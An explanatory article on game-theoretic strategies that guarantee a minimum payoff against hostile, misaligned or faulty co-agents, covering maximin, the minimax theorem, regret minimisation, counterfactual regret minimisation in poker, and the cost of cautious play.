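# Strategies that guarantee a minimum outcome against misaligned or adversarial agents

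## What does it mean to guarantee a minimum outcome against other agents?

A strategy guarantees a minimum outcome when the agent that follows it gets at least a stated result, whatever the other agents do within a stated range. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties choose. John von Neumann proved its central theorem in 1928. In their 1944 book, he and Oskar Morgenstern described the amount a player can get "irrespective of what his opponent does", and *Maximin equilibrium* (Ismail, 2014) starts from that passage. Computer scientists later took up a similar aim, which was to keep networks of machines working when some of the machines break down or fall under an attacker's control.

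The other decision-makers are the agent's co-agents. A co-agent is anyone or anything whose choices affect the agent's outcome, whether friendly, indifferent or hostile.

### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that gives every player a number, its payoff, for each combination of actions. A pure strategy picks one action with certainty. A mixed strategy chooses among actions with fixed probabilities and is judged by its expected payoff, the average over the randomness. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, "always rock" is a pure strategy and "each with probability one third" is a mixed one. The game is also zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other side's loss. In a general-sum game, the players' interests may partly conflict and partly agree, so both can do well or both can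 do badly.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, provided the players can randomise over their actions. Economists mostly use equilibrium to predict behaviour. As advice to a single agent it is incomplete, because it doesn't limit how much one player's deviation can hurt the others. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) illustrates this with a group of bargainers. If all of them stay at the table, each receives 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave receive 1 and those who stay receive 0. Everyone staying is an equilibrium, because a player who leaves alone drops from 2 to 1. Yet if even one player leaves, for whatever reason, everyone who stayed receives 0.

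### The security level and the minimax theorem

The security level, also called the maximin value or safety level, is the highest expected payoff that an agent can be sure of. To find it, take one of the agent's mixed strategies, s, and look for the co-agents' behaviour, t, that leaves the agent with the lowest expected payoff u(s, t). Do this for every mixed strategy and keep the best of the worst cases:

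v = max over s of ( min over t of u(s, t) )

A strategy that reaches v is a maximin strategy. With several co-agents, t ranges over all their joint choices, as if a single opponent controlled them all. The inner search is easier than it looks, because the payoff against a mixture of actions is an average of the payoffs against the actions themselves. Some pure action therefore always does the most damage, and only the pure ones need checking. (The outer search takes an algorithm, usually linear programming.)

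Halpern's bargainers have a security level of 1, because an agent who leaves gets 1 whatever the others do, and no mixed strategy has a better worst case. Staying can bring 2 but guarantees only 0. In rock-paper-scissors, every pure strategy guarantees only −1, while playing each move with equal probability guarantees an average of 0, since any reply wins, loses and ties equally often. Mixing helps because an opponent who knows the probabilities still doesn't know which move will be played.

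Suppose instead that the opponent commits to a strategy first and the agent replies knowing it. The opponent will choose the strategy that makes the agent's best reply as weak as possible, which gives the agent min over t of ( max over s of u(s, t) ). Extra knowledge cannot hurt the agent, so this value is never below the security level. With pure strategies in rock-paper-scissors, the agent gets −1 if it commits first and +1 if it replies, which is the widest possible gap. Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that with mixed strategies and finitely many actions, the two values are equal. If we call this shared value v, the agent can secure v and an opponent bent on harming it can hold it to v, so no strategy can guarantee more.

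*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021), a thesis on programs for games such as poker, works out what the theorem implies for two-player zero-sum games. In these games, equilibrium strategies and maximin strategies are the same. All equilibria have the same value, so it does not matter which one the agent picks. An agent that plays an equilibrium strategy and alternates between the two seats cannot lose on average against any opponent, but it may well fail to win. For example, in rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move with equal probability only breaks even against somebody who always plays rock.

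Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) point out in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* that in general-sum games the minimax theorem still applies to one player's payoffs taken alone, because the worst case amounts to a zero-sum game against an imagined opponent who wants only to lower them. However, equilibrium strategies no longer guarantee a player's security level. Every equilibrium gives each player at least that much, but only if the others play the same equilibrium. Hargreaves Heap and Seven construct a game with two equilibria, worth 4 and 3 to the row player. If both players choose between the two by independent coin tosses, each averages 1.75, less than the 2 that either could have secured alone.

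The exploitability of a strategy in a zero-sum game is the value of the game minus the strategy's expected payoff against its worst opponent. It measures how far the strategy falls short of the best possible guarantee. A maximin strategy has exploitability 0, and "always rock" in rock-paper-scissors has exploitability 1. For a pair of strategies, Schmid averages the two players' shortfalls. Schmid notes that, because exploitability measures only the worst case, a strong chess program that one clever line of play can beat has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns.

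### Aumann's game

In a small example, the equilibrium strategy differs from the safe one. The example comes from the game theorist Robert Aumann's *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value* (1985). *Competitive Safety Analysis* (Tennenholtz, 2011) used it as the starting point for a theory of designing agents that do not rely on the rationality of others. The row player chooses Top or Bottom, and the column player chooses Left or Right. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

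| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| Bottom | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

No pair of pure strategies is stable, so the players must randomize. If the column player chooses Left with probability q, Top gives the row player an expected payoff of 2q + 4(1 − q) and Bottom gives 6q. These are equal at q = 1/2. The same calculation with the column player's payoffs shows that the row player must also choose each strategy with probability 1/2. In equilibrium, each player's expected payoff is 3.

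Playing each row half the time earns the row player (2 + 6)/2 = 4 against Left but only (4 + 0)/2 = 2 against Right, so the strategy guarantees only 2. The column player gets 3 from either column against this strategy, so it loses nothing by choosing Right. The row player can therefore lose a third of its equilibrium payoff because of a choice that doesn't affect the column player's own payoff.

To find the maximin strategy, let the row player choose Top with probability p. Its expected payoff is 2p + 6(1 − p) against Left and 4p against Right. As p rises, the first payoff falls and the second rises, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal. This happens at p = 3/4, where both are 3.

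| Row player's strategy | Against Left | Against Right | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Top | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Half Top, half Bottom (equilibrium) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Three quarters Top, one quarter Bottom (maximin) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The row player can guarantee an expected payoff equal to its equilibrium payoff by using a strategy other than its equilibrium strategy. In the zero-sum game built from the row player's payoffs alone, playing each action with probability one half has an exploitability of 1.

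Aumann wrote of games with this property that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies". The objection to both players using maximin instead is that each could gain by switching. If the column player plays its maximin strategy (Left with probability one quarter), the row player could earn 3.5 by always choosing Top. If the column player expects the row player to play maximin, it could earn 4.5 by always choosing Left. This is a fair objection to maximin as a prediction of what two clever players will do, but it has little force against maximin as a precaution, because the row player gets 3 whatever the column player expects or decides.

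Tennenholtz proved that a player's maximin guarantee equals their equilibrium payoff in any two-by-two game without ties or dominated actions (actions that another action matches or beats whatever the opponent does), provided the maximin strategy mixes both actions. If the row player's payoffs are a, b in the top row and c, d in the bottom row, both values equal (ad − bc)/(a − b − c + d), which is −24/−8 = 3 in Aumann's game. The two values can differ when the maximin strategy is pure. In another of Tennenholtz's examples, the player can guarantee 50 but would expect 52 in equilibrium. In larger games the gap can be much larger.

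### The four parts of a guarantee

A full statement of a guarantee such as "the row player is guaranteed 3" specifies which behaviours by the other agents it covers, what quantity it protects, the bound on that quantity, and how reliably the bound holds. Stating all four lets readers compare guarantees from different fields.

The behaviour set is the set of co-agent behaviours against which the claim is meant to hold. In Aumann's game, it contains every pure and mixed strategy of the column player, including strategies chosen with full knowledge of the probabilities 3/4 and 1/4. It excludes a column player who sees the outcome of the row player's draw before moving. Such a player would answer Top with Left and Bottom with Right, reducing the row player's average to 1.5. Other behaviour sets limit how many co-agents may misbehave, but not how they misbehave. Halpern discusses one such property,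 t-immunity, which requires that nobody who follows the plan ends up worse off if up to t others depart from it. Staying at the bargaining table fails this requirement even when t = 1.

The protected quantity in the example is the row player's expected payoff, but it could also be the time to finish a task, the distance to the nearest car, or agreement among honest machines. *On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part One)* (2015) extends security strategies to games whose payoffs are entire probability distributions, which matters to anyone more worried about a rare disaster than a mediocre average. The bound is the guaranteed value of the protected quantity, which is 3 in the example. A bound can be true but worthless, such as "at least 0", which holds for every strategy in Aumann's game.

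A bound may hold always, on average, or with high probability. The maximin strategy guarantees 3 only on average. If the column player chooses Right, the row player gets 0 in one play out of four. "Always Top" guarantees only 2, but it does so in every play, so an agent that cannot survive a single 0 should prefer it. Repeated play turns the average bound into one that holds with high probability. If the row player makes a fresh draw for each of 1,000 plays, its chance of averaging below 2.75 is less than one in 2,000, even if the column player adapts to everything it has seen so far. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely an average is to stray far from its expected value.

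### Hostile, misaligned and faulty co-agents

A co-agent can cause harm because it is hostile, misaligned or faulty. A hostile co-agent wants the agent to do badly. *Byzantine Game Theory* (2025), for example, describes malicious agents whose utility comes from other agents' losses or from the poor performance of the whole system. A misaligned co-agent pursues its own aims and causes harm when that serves them, or as a side effect. A faulty co-agent may share the agent's aims but act wrongly because of a software error, a garbled message or a misunderstanding of the game.

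Computer scientists classify agents a little differently. *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (2024) distinguishes altruistic agents, which follow the rules regardless of incentives, rational agents, which break them when they benefit, and Byzantine agents, which may do anything. The Byzantine class includes both hostile and faulty agents because they often look alike from outside. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that exchange answers, defines faulty agents, which follow the procedure but produce wrong answers, separately from adversarial agents, which need not follow it. It then assumes that the remaining agents cannot tell the two apart. Motives are no easier to infer from behaviour. Halpern observes that people who shared their music for nothing on the file-sharing network Gnutella looked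 irrational to anyone who assumed that they cared only about their own downloads. They may have enjoyed being the ones who supplied it.

With a worst-case bound, an agent doesn't need to sort co-agents by kind. Suppose a row player who plays half and half faces one of three column players. A hostile one picks Right to hurt the row player, one that pursues its own payoff is indifferent and may play Right, and a broken one is stuck on Right. When they play Right, the row player gets 2 against each of them, but its maximin strategy would get 3. If the lowest payoff over the behaviour set is v, every behaviour in the set leaves the agent with at least v, whatever process produced it. The bound also holds when the agent is uncertain which kind of co-agent is present, because an average of numbers that are all at least v is at least v.

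Calculating the maximin strategy therefore requires only the agent's own payoffs and a list of what the co-agents can do. Calculating the equilibrium strategy also requires the co-agents' payoffs. Suppose the column player values Top-Left at 10 instead of 6. The row player's equilibrium probability of playing Top falls from one half to one third, while the maximin probability stays at three quarters. Not needing the co-agents' payoffs is very useful when they are hostile, because their payoffs are then hard to establish. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* notes that their aim may be anything from delaying a decision to causing disagreement. Researchers in distributed computing have therefore preferred guarantees that assume nothing about the adversary's payoffs.

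Knowing an opponent's motives can still help by shrinking the set of behaviours a guarantee must cover. Ismail objects to maximin strategies because they ignore what the opponent wants, and illustrates this with a two-by-two game in which the row player can secure 3. Suppose both players gain a third action, "trick". An opponent who plays it against either of the original actions gets 0, which is less than they would get from any original outcome, and leaves the row player with slightly less than zero. The row player's security level falls from 3 to 0 because of a move that no self-interested opponent would make against those actions. Ruling out that move restores the guarantee of 3, but only against self-interested opponents, since a hostile or broken one could still make it.

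Classical methods for reaching agreement among networked computers work only if fewer than one third of them are Byzantine. *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems* (2019) describes the hope that a system could tolerate half or even all of its participants being adversaries, assuming they are rational and will not pay just to cause chaos. This sometimes appears achievable in closed systems with firmly established identities. But the paper argues that an open system in which everyone is either rational or Byzantine cannot in general be secure.

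## How is a worst-case strategy computed?

A few lines of algebra were enough to find the maximin strategy in Aumann's game, but larger games need an algorithm. The right algorithm depends on whether the players choose once, move through a series of situations that everyone can see, or act on information that others lack.

### Linear programming for a single choice

Write the agent's payoffs as a table with one row for each of its own actions and one column for each of the co-agent's, so that A(i, j) is the payoff when the agent picks row i and the co-agent picks column j. Game theorists call this a matrix game. Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, starts from a target. Suppose the agent would be content with an expected payoff of u. Its probabilities x(1), …, x(m) meet the target if they yield at least u against every column. The security level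 is the largest target that some set of probabilities can meet:

maximise u, subject to

x(1)·A(1, j) + … + x(m)·A(m, j) ≥ u for every column j

x(1) + … + x(m) = 1, with every x(i) ≥ 0

This is a linear program because the unknowns are only multiplied by constants and added together. Standard software solves it in time that grows polynomially with the size of the table.

Suppose an agent can protect one of two sites, worth 3 and 1. An attacker picks a site to attack without seeing the agent's choice. If it is unprotected, the agent loses the site's value.

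| | Attack site 1 | Attack site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Protect site 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Protect site 2 | −3 | 0 |

If the agent protects site 1 with probability p, the program's constraints are −3(1 − p) ≥ u and −p ≥ u. As in Aumann's game, the best p makes the two left-hand sides equal, at p = 3/4. The agent's expected loss is then at most 0.75. Always protecting the valuable site would risk a loss of 1, and tossing a coin would risk an expected loss of 1.5.

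The attacker also has a linear program, which minimises the most the agent can get. Its solution is to attack site 1 with probability 1/4. The agent's expected loss is then 0.75 whichever site it protects, so no strategy of the agent's can do better. The attacker mostly attacks the less valuable site because the agent mostly guards the other one. Schmid shows that the two programs form a dual pair, whose optimal values must be equal, and this proves the minimax theorem.

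### Games with states

Most interactions involve more than one choice, and early choices affect later ones. Shapley introduced a model of such interactions in *Stochastic Games* (1953). The game is always in one of finitely many states. In each round, both players choose an action, the agent receives a payoff r, and the game moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and both actions. A payoff n rounds ahead is multiplied by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Littman notes that γ can also represent the probability that the game continues after each round.

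Let V(s) be the agent's security level when the game starts in state s. Shapley's recursion is

V(s) = value of the matrix game with entries r + γ·E[V(next state)]

where E is the average over the possible next states. Each entry adds what the agent gets now to what it can still secure afterwards. Since V appears on both sides, the usual method is value iteration: set V to 0 everywhere, solve one matrix game per state, put the results back into the entries, and repeat.

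In the two-site example, let a successful attack end the game and a failed one lead to another round, with γ = 0.5. It is as if the attacker tossed a coin after each failure to decide whether to come back. Only one state matters, and its table is

| | Attack site 1 | Attack site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Protect site 1 | 0.5V | −1 |
| Protect site 2 | −3 | 0.5V |

When V = 0, this is the old table, whose value is −0.75. With c = 0.5V, the formula for two-by-two games gives a value of (c² − 3)/(2c + 4). Putting in V = −0.75 gives −0.880, the next pass gives −0.899, and the sequence converges to about −0.903. Each pass gives the agent's security level for a limited number of attempts, so −0.880 is its security level if the attacker gets at most two.

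*Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2021) explains why the iteration must converge. If no entry of a matrix game changes by more than d, the game's value changes by at most d. Each pass multiplies the old estimate of V by γ before entering it in the table, so the largest error shrinks to at most γ times its previous size. With the γ used here, the error is guaranteed to at least halve on each pass, and it actually falls faster than that.

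The agent's best probabilities change as well. A blocked attack now leads to an expected future loss of about 0.45, so blocking at site 2 reduces the agent's expected loss by only 0.55 instead of 1, while blocking at site 1 still reduces it by 2.55. The agent should therefore protect site 1 with probability 0.823. If it kept protecting site 1 with probability 3/4, its expected loss against an attacker who always attacked site 1 would be 1.2.

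The agent doesn't need to remember earlier rounds. *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (2018) gives a version of Shapley's theorem in which both players have optimal strategies that choose actions with fixed probabilities in each state. Even an attacker who remembers everything cannot push the agent below V. When the players move in turn and see every move, as in chess, the agent doesn't need to randomise either. It can choose the action that leaves it best off after the opponent's most damaging reply.

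Littman notes that some games without discounting have no optimal strategy, because the agent always does better by delaying a risky action a little longer. For any margin, however small, the agent can still guarantee an average payoff per round within that margin of a fixed value if the game lasts long enough.

Ozdaglar and colleagues add that Shapley's iteration has no counterpart for finding equilibria in general-sum games, where a matrix game has no single value to put back into the table. An agent that only wants its security level avoids this problem because it can fill in its tables using only its own payoffs.

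### Regret and the guarantee it implies

An agent that plays the same game many times can approach its security level without first solving the game, provided it sees after each round what each of its actions would have earned. Its regret after T rounds is the total payoff that the best single action would have earned if played every round, minus the sum of the agent's own expected payoffs, where each round's expectation is over the agent's random choice of action.

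Low regret implies a guarantee. Let v be the security level and x\* a maximin strategy. Whatever the co-agents did in a given round, x\* would have earned at least v in expectation, so over T rounds it would have earned at least Tv. Since x\* is a mixture of single actions, its total is an average of their totals, and the best single action must have earned at least as much. The agent's own total is that best total minus its regret R. Dividing by T gives

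average payoff ≥ v − R/T

The argument holds round by round, so it covers co-agents who change their behaviour in response to the agent's. The agent still needs a rule that keeps R/T small, and that rule can't be predictable. With two actions, an opponent who can foresee the agent's choice and control the payoffs can give the chosen action a payoff of 0 and the other a payoff of 1 in every round. After T rounds, one of the two actions would have a total payoff of at least T/2, while the agent's total would be 0.

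The best-known rule that works is Hedge. It gives each action a weight of exp(β × the total that the action would have earned so far) and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. The constant β sets how sharply the rule favours past success. Suppose that there are N actions and that payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The weights sum to N at the start. At the end the sum is at least exp(βG), where G is the total of the best single action. In a round where Hedge expects to earn g, the sum grows by a factor of at most exp(βg + β²/8), by the lemma behind Hoeffding's inequality. Taking logarithms and adding up the rounds gives

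βG − ln N ≤ β × (Hedge's total) + Tβ²/8

and so R ≤ (ln N)/β + Tβ/8. The right-hand side is smallest at β = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals √(T ln N / 2).

With two actions and 10,000 rounds, regret is at most 58.9, a shortfall of at most about 0.006 a round. (Schmid's looser bound works out at about 0.012.) In the one-round version of the two-site game, repeated 10,000 times, payoffs span 3 units instead of 1, so the shortfall is at most about 0.018 and the average expected loss at most about 0.768. Adding actions raises the bound only slightly because it depends on N through its logarithm. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many rounds, and Schmid reports that no rule can improve on this rate against an arbitrary adversary.

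Regret matching, a simpler method, chooses each action with a probability proportional to its positive regret, which is how much more the agent would have earned by always playing that action. Actions with regrets of 3, 1 and −2 get probabilities of 3/4, 1/4 and 0. If no regret is positive, the rule picks at random. Its regret bound, √(NT), is weaker than Hedge's, but it has no constant to tune.

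### From low regret to a maximin strategy

An agent can also use these rules before it meets any opponent, by simulating both sides of a zero-sum game. If the average regret after many rounds is ε₁ for the agent and ε₂ for the simulated opponent, then the agent averaged at least v − ε₁, by the bound above. The opponent could have lowered that average by at most ε₂ by playing a single action throughout. Any single action gives the same average result against the agent's changing strategies as against the average of those strategies. The agent's average strategy therefore guarantees at least v − ε₁ − ε₂ against every action, so its exploitability is at most ε₁ + ε₂. As both regrets shrink, the average strategy approaches a maximin strategy.

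Averaging alone is not enough. Suppose each side in the two-site game makes the best reply to the other's last move. The agent protects the site just attacked, the attacker switches to the other site, and the cycle repeats. On average, the agent protects each site half the time, which has a worst-case loss of 1.5, twice the lowest achievable. An old remedy is fictitious play, in which each side makes the best reply to the other's average behaviour so far. In two-player zero-sum games those averages approach an equilibrium, although Schmid warns that the number of rounds needed can grow exponentially.

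### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Poker adds hidden information. A player must act in the same way in all situations that it cannot tell apart, and game theorists call such a group an information set. In a game with 100 information sets and two actions at each, the agent has 2¹⁰⁰ pure strategies, about 10³⁰, which is too many to list in the table of the matrix game. A linear program can avoid the table by using the probabilities of the agent's own sequences of actions as its unknowns, because there are only about 200 such sequences. Even so, Schmid describes regret methods as the most successful for games with hidden information.

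Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, found a way to run a separate regret rule at every information set. Their algorithm, counterfactual regret minimisation or CFR, simulates both players and repeats five steps:

1. At each information set, turn the regrets accumulated so far into probabilities, usually by regret matching.
2. Go down the game tree and work out how likely chance and the opponent are to bring about each situation, assuming that the player itself does all it can to get there. The word "counterfactual" refers to this assumption.
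3. Come back up the tree and give each action its counterfactual value: the expected payoff that follows it, weighted by the likelihoods from step 2.
4. Subtract the average value under the current probabilities from each action's value, and add the difference to that action's regret.
5. Add the current probabilities to a running average, weighted by how likely the player's own strategy is to reach that information set.

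Kuhn poker is small enough to work through by hand. Two players each stake 1 and receive one card from a jack, a queen and a king. Suppose the agent holds the queen and the opponent bets 1 more. Calling loses 2 against the king and wins 2 against the jack, while folding loses 1. Each of the two possible deals has probability 1/6. If the opponent always bets with the king and bets half the time with the jack, the king deal has weight 1/6 and the jack deal has weight 1/12. The counterfactual value of calling is then −2/6 + 2/12 = −1/6, and the value of folding is −(1/6 + 1/12) = −1/4. If the agent currently calls half the time, its average value is −5/24. The regret for calling therefore rises by 1/24 and the regret for folding falls by 1/24, so the agent moves towards calling. The simulated opponent will in turn update its regrets and bluff less often with the jack.

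The weights in step 2 leave out the player's own probabilities so that the agent still learns what it could gain from lines of play it currently avoids. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret for the whole game is at most the sum of its positive regrets at the separate information sets. Each local rule keeps its regret growing more slowly than the number of iterations, so the average regret for the whole game goes to zero and the average strategy approaches a maximin strategy, as in the matrix case. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an error bound proportional to the number of information sets, the square root of the number of actions and the range of payoffs, divided by √T. An analyst can stop at any time and keep the current average strategy, with a bound on how far it falls short of the maximin value.

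A variant called CFR+ resets negative regrets to zero, updates the players in turn and gives later iterations more weight in the average. It often converges much faster than its proven bound, and Schmid writes that nobody really knows why. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018) constructs a two-player zero-sum game in which the error shrinks more slowly than 1/T.

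The argument for the average strategy holds only in two-player zero-sum games. In other games, CFR converges only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker kind of equilibrium in which the players' choices may depend on one another. The proof fails in these games because a bound on the opponent's regret limits the harm to the agent only when the opponent's gain is the agent's loss. With a single co-agent whose interests are not opposed to the agent's, the agent can make the proof apply by giving the simulated opponent the negative of the agent's payoffs.

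### Why large games are hard

Plain CFR visits the whole game tree in every iteration. *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* describes poker games so large that even a moderate number of these iterations is infeasible. The developers of Libratus and Pluribus, two strong poker programs, therefore used a version of CFR that samples parts of the tree. Each iteration takes much less computation, but the sampled values are noisy and the regret bound holds only with high probability.

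Hidden information makes it hard to break the game tree into pieces. In chess, a player can choose a move by looking only at what may follow from the current position. In poker, the value of a large bet with a weak hand depends on how often the player would have made the same bet with a strong one, because the opponent will respond to the mixture. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that the most successful earlier methods transformed the problem using the information that all players share. This takes more computation as the amount of hidden information grows. The computation is manageable in Texas hold'em, where a player can hold 1,326 different hands, but not in the board game Stratego, where each side arranges its pieces in secret and there are more than 10³³ possible configurations.

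When a game is too large to solve directly, researchers have often used abstraction. They merge similar situations or drop some of the actions, solve the smaller game, and translate the answer back. Zinkevich and colleagues used CFR on simplified versions of limit hold'em (poker with fixed bet sizes) with up to 10¹² states, a hundred times more than earlier methods could handle. The resulting guarantee applies to the simplified game and may not hold in the full one. Suppose the agent in the two-site example had left out a third site, worth 2, to keep its model small. Its strategy would never protect that site, so its worst-case loss would be 2 instead of the calculated 0.75. If it had included all three sites, it would protect the sites worth 3 and 2 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, limiting its expected loss to 1.2.

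An agent can simplify the problem by ignoring some of its own options. The guarantee it calculates will still hold, though it may be lower than the best one available. If the agent ignores some of the opponent's options, the guarantee may be false.

Subgame solving recovers some of the lost precision. The program computes a rough strategy for the whole game in advance, then works out a finer one for the part it has reached. It can't assume that the opponent got there by playing as expected, because an opponent could exploit that assumption. It therefore solves an auxiliary "gadget" game, built so that the refined strategy is robust to any opponent. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) found that a gadget game typically has infinitely many equilibria, which are equally good inside it but perform very differently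 in the full game. In the paper's benchmark games, choosing among these equilibria more carefully could cut the overall strategy's exploitability by more than half.

### How large a game can be

The largest well-known success with a worst-case bound is two-player limit hold'em, which has 3.16 × 10¹⁷ states. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues used CFR+ to essentially solve the full game, bringing the remaining exploitability close to zero. According to the 2026 survey, it was the first non-trivial game of hidden information played competitively by humans to be essentially solved.

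For larger games, the evidence comes from matches. Sokota and colleagues trained a Stratego program, Ataraxos, for a few thousand dollars by having neural networks play against themselves. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned extra money for every win or draw. The result makes an easily found weakness unlikely, but one expert playing 20 games can try only a small fraction of what an opponent might do in Stratego.

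Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, report a similar result for a real-time strategy game in which players see only part of the map. Their agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18 after seven days of training on four graphics processors. Win rates against particular people do not guarantee a minimum result against other opponents. Finding that minimum would require computing the best possible reply to the agent, and an exact search for that reply has to cover the same enormous game tree.

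## How much does an agent give up by preparing for the worst?

An agent that can compute its maximin strategy still has to decide whether to use it, because a strategy designed for adversaries may do badly with other agents. Depending on the game, an agent that uses it can give up nothing or nearly all of the payoff it could have received.

### When caution is free

Caution cost the row player nothing in Aumann's game, and the theorem by Tennenholtz that explains why has a short proof. It needs a two-by-two game without ties or dominated actions and a maximin strategy that mixes both actions. With the row player's payoffs again a, b in the top row and c, d in the bottom row, write D for a − b − c + d. In the mixed equilibrium, the column player chooses Left with the probability q that makes the two rows equally good for the row player:

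qa + (1 − q)b = qc + (1 − q)d, so q = (d − b)/D

This q lies between 0 and 1 because if Bottom is better against Right, Top must be better against Left, since otherwise Bottom would dominate it. Substituting q into the left-hand side gives the row player's equilibrium payoff, (ad − bc)/D.

For its maximin strategy, the row player chooses Top with the probability p that makes the two columns equally bad for it:

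pa + (1 − p)c = pb + (1 − p)d, so p = (d − c)/D

Putting p back into the left-hand side gives (ad − bc)/D again.

The two values agree because q depends only on the row player's payoffs and is the same mixture that a hostile column player would use to hold the row player to its security level. A self-interested column player therefore holds the row player to that level too.

The proof fails when the formula for p gives a number that isn't a probability. This happens in Tennenholtz's game, where the row player gets 100 or 40 from Top and 60 or 50 from Bottom. There p would have to be −0.2, so the row player's safest strategy is to always play Bottom, which guarantees 50. Its equilibrium strategy is a coin toss between the rows, which has an equilibrium payoff of 52 but guarantees only 45. Always playing Bottom therefore guarantees 2 less than the equilibrium payoff, but 5 more than the equilibrium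 strategy guarantees.

Tennenholtz's main application is load balancing. Two players each send a message over one of two lines. The fast line is worth 1 and the slow line 0.8, but players who share a line get half its value each. One player's payoffs are

| | Other takes fast line | Other takes slow line |
|---|---|---|
| Take fast line | 0.5 | 1 |
| Take slow line | 0.8 | 0.4 |

In the mixed equilibrium, each player takes the fast line with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 0.667. A player using the maximin strategy takes it with probability 4/9 and has the same expected payoff whatever the other player does. The equilibrium strategy guarantees an expected payoff of only 0.6, which a player gets when the other always takes the fast line.

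Caution gives up nothing only when the players have no way to coordinate. The theorem compares caution with the mixed equilibrium, which can be a poor outcome for everyone. The game has two other equilibria, in which the players take different lines. One player gets 1 and the other 0.8, so both do better than 0.667, and neither wants to switch. Or suppose two voters each get 1 if they agree on a leader and 0 if they don't. The maximin strategy guarantees each voter 0.5, the same as the mixed equilibrium payoff, but agreeing on either candidate would give both voters 1.

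Tennenholtz extends the result to larger two-player games in which payoffs depend on which actions the players chose but not on who chose which, provided there is an equilibrium that uses every action. The agent only has to copy its co-agent's equilibrium probabilities. Pruzhansky's *Maximin play in completely mixed strategic games* (2013) reports that the guarantee matches the equilibrium payoff under fairly general conditions when every player's equilibrium strategy uses all its actions. *Some interesting properties of maximin strategies* gives necessary and sufficient conditions for this match in games with any number of players.

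### Guaranteeing a fraction of the equilibrium payoff

When the guarantee falls short of the equilibrium payoff, the ratio between them measures how much the agent gives up. Tennenholtz calls a strategy C-competitive if it guarantees at least 1/C of the agent's lowest equilibrium payoff in the limit as the number of other players grows. The agent has to use the same strategy regardless of how many other players there are.

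Take the two lines again, with n players, and let the slow line be worth α. A line shared by k players gives each of them 1/k of its value. In equilibrium, the players spread out until both lines pay about the same, roughly (1 + α)/n each. Now let the agent take the fast line with probability α/(1 + α) and the slow one otherwise. If a share β of the others take the slow line, the agent expects about

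α/(1 + α) × 1/(nβ(1 − β))

The agent's payoff is lowest at β = 1/2, when the others split evenly between the two lines, because crowding onto one would leave the other nearly empty for the agent. The ratio of the equilibrium payoff to the guarantee is then (1 + α)²/(4α), which is about 1.01 when the slow line is worth α = 0.8.

| Setting | Condition | C |
|---|---|---|
| Two lines, many players | Slow line worth at least half the fast one | 9/8 |
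| Two lines, many players | Any speeds | 4/3 |
| Any number of lines, many players | Average speed at most k times the slowest | k |
| First-price auction | Independent values, uniform between 0 and 1, no bids above value | e ≈ 2.72 |

The ratio of 9/8 occurs at α = 1/2. If the slow line is worth less than a third of the fast one, the agent should always take the fast line, which keeps the ratio at or below 4/3. With more lines, the agent chooses each with probability inversely proportional to its speed. Tennenholtz calls a network k-regular when it meets the condition in the third row. k can be a loose bound on the ratio. For three lines with speeds 1, 0.8 and 0.6, k is 1.33, but the actual ratio is 1.04 by the same formula that gives k.

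In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. With n bidders, each bidder's equilibrium bid is 1 − 1/n times its value for the item. If the others bid their full values instead, the agent's chance of winning is multiplied by (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which never falls below 1/e. Tennenholtz excludes bids above a bidder's own value because no bidder gains from them. This exclusion is harmless when finding an equilibrium, but it matters for a guarantee because a rival willing to overpay just to keep the item from the agent could reduce the agent's payoff to 0.

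### When caution is expensive

The stag hunt is the standard example of a precaution that can mean giving up a larger payoff. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. A hunter who goes after hare gets 2 whatever the other does. If both go after the stag, they get 5 each, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets 0.

Hunting hare is the maximin strategy, with a security level of 2, and any chance of hunting stag lowers the guarantee. If both hunters are cautious, each gives up 3 of a possible 5. Hare would still be the maximin strategy if the stag were worth 500, because a stag hunter could still end up with 0, so there is no limit to how much a cautious agent can forgo this way. Tennenholtz's ratio nevertheless shows no loss from hunting hare, because the lowest equilibrium payoff is also 2. The ratio is a fair measure in congested networks, where equilibrium payoffs are about the same,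 but it is misleading when they differ widely.

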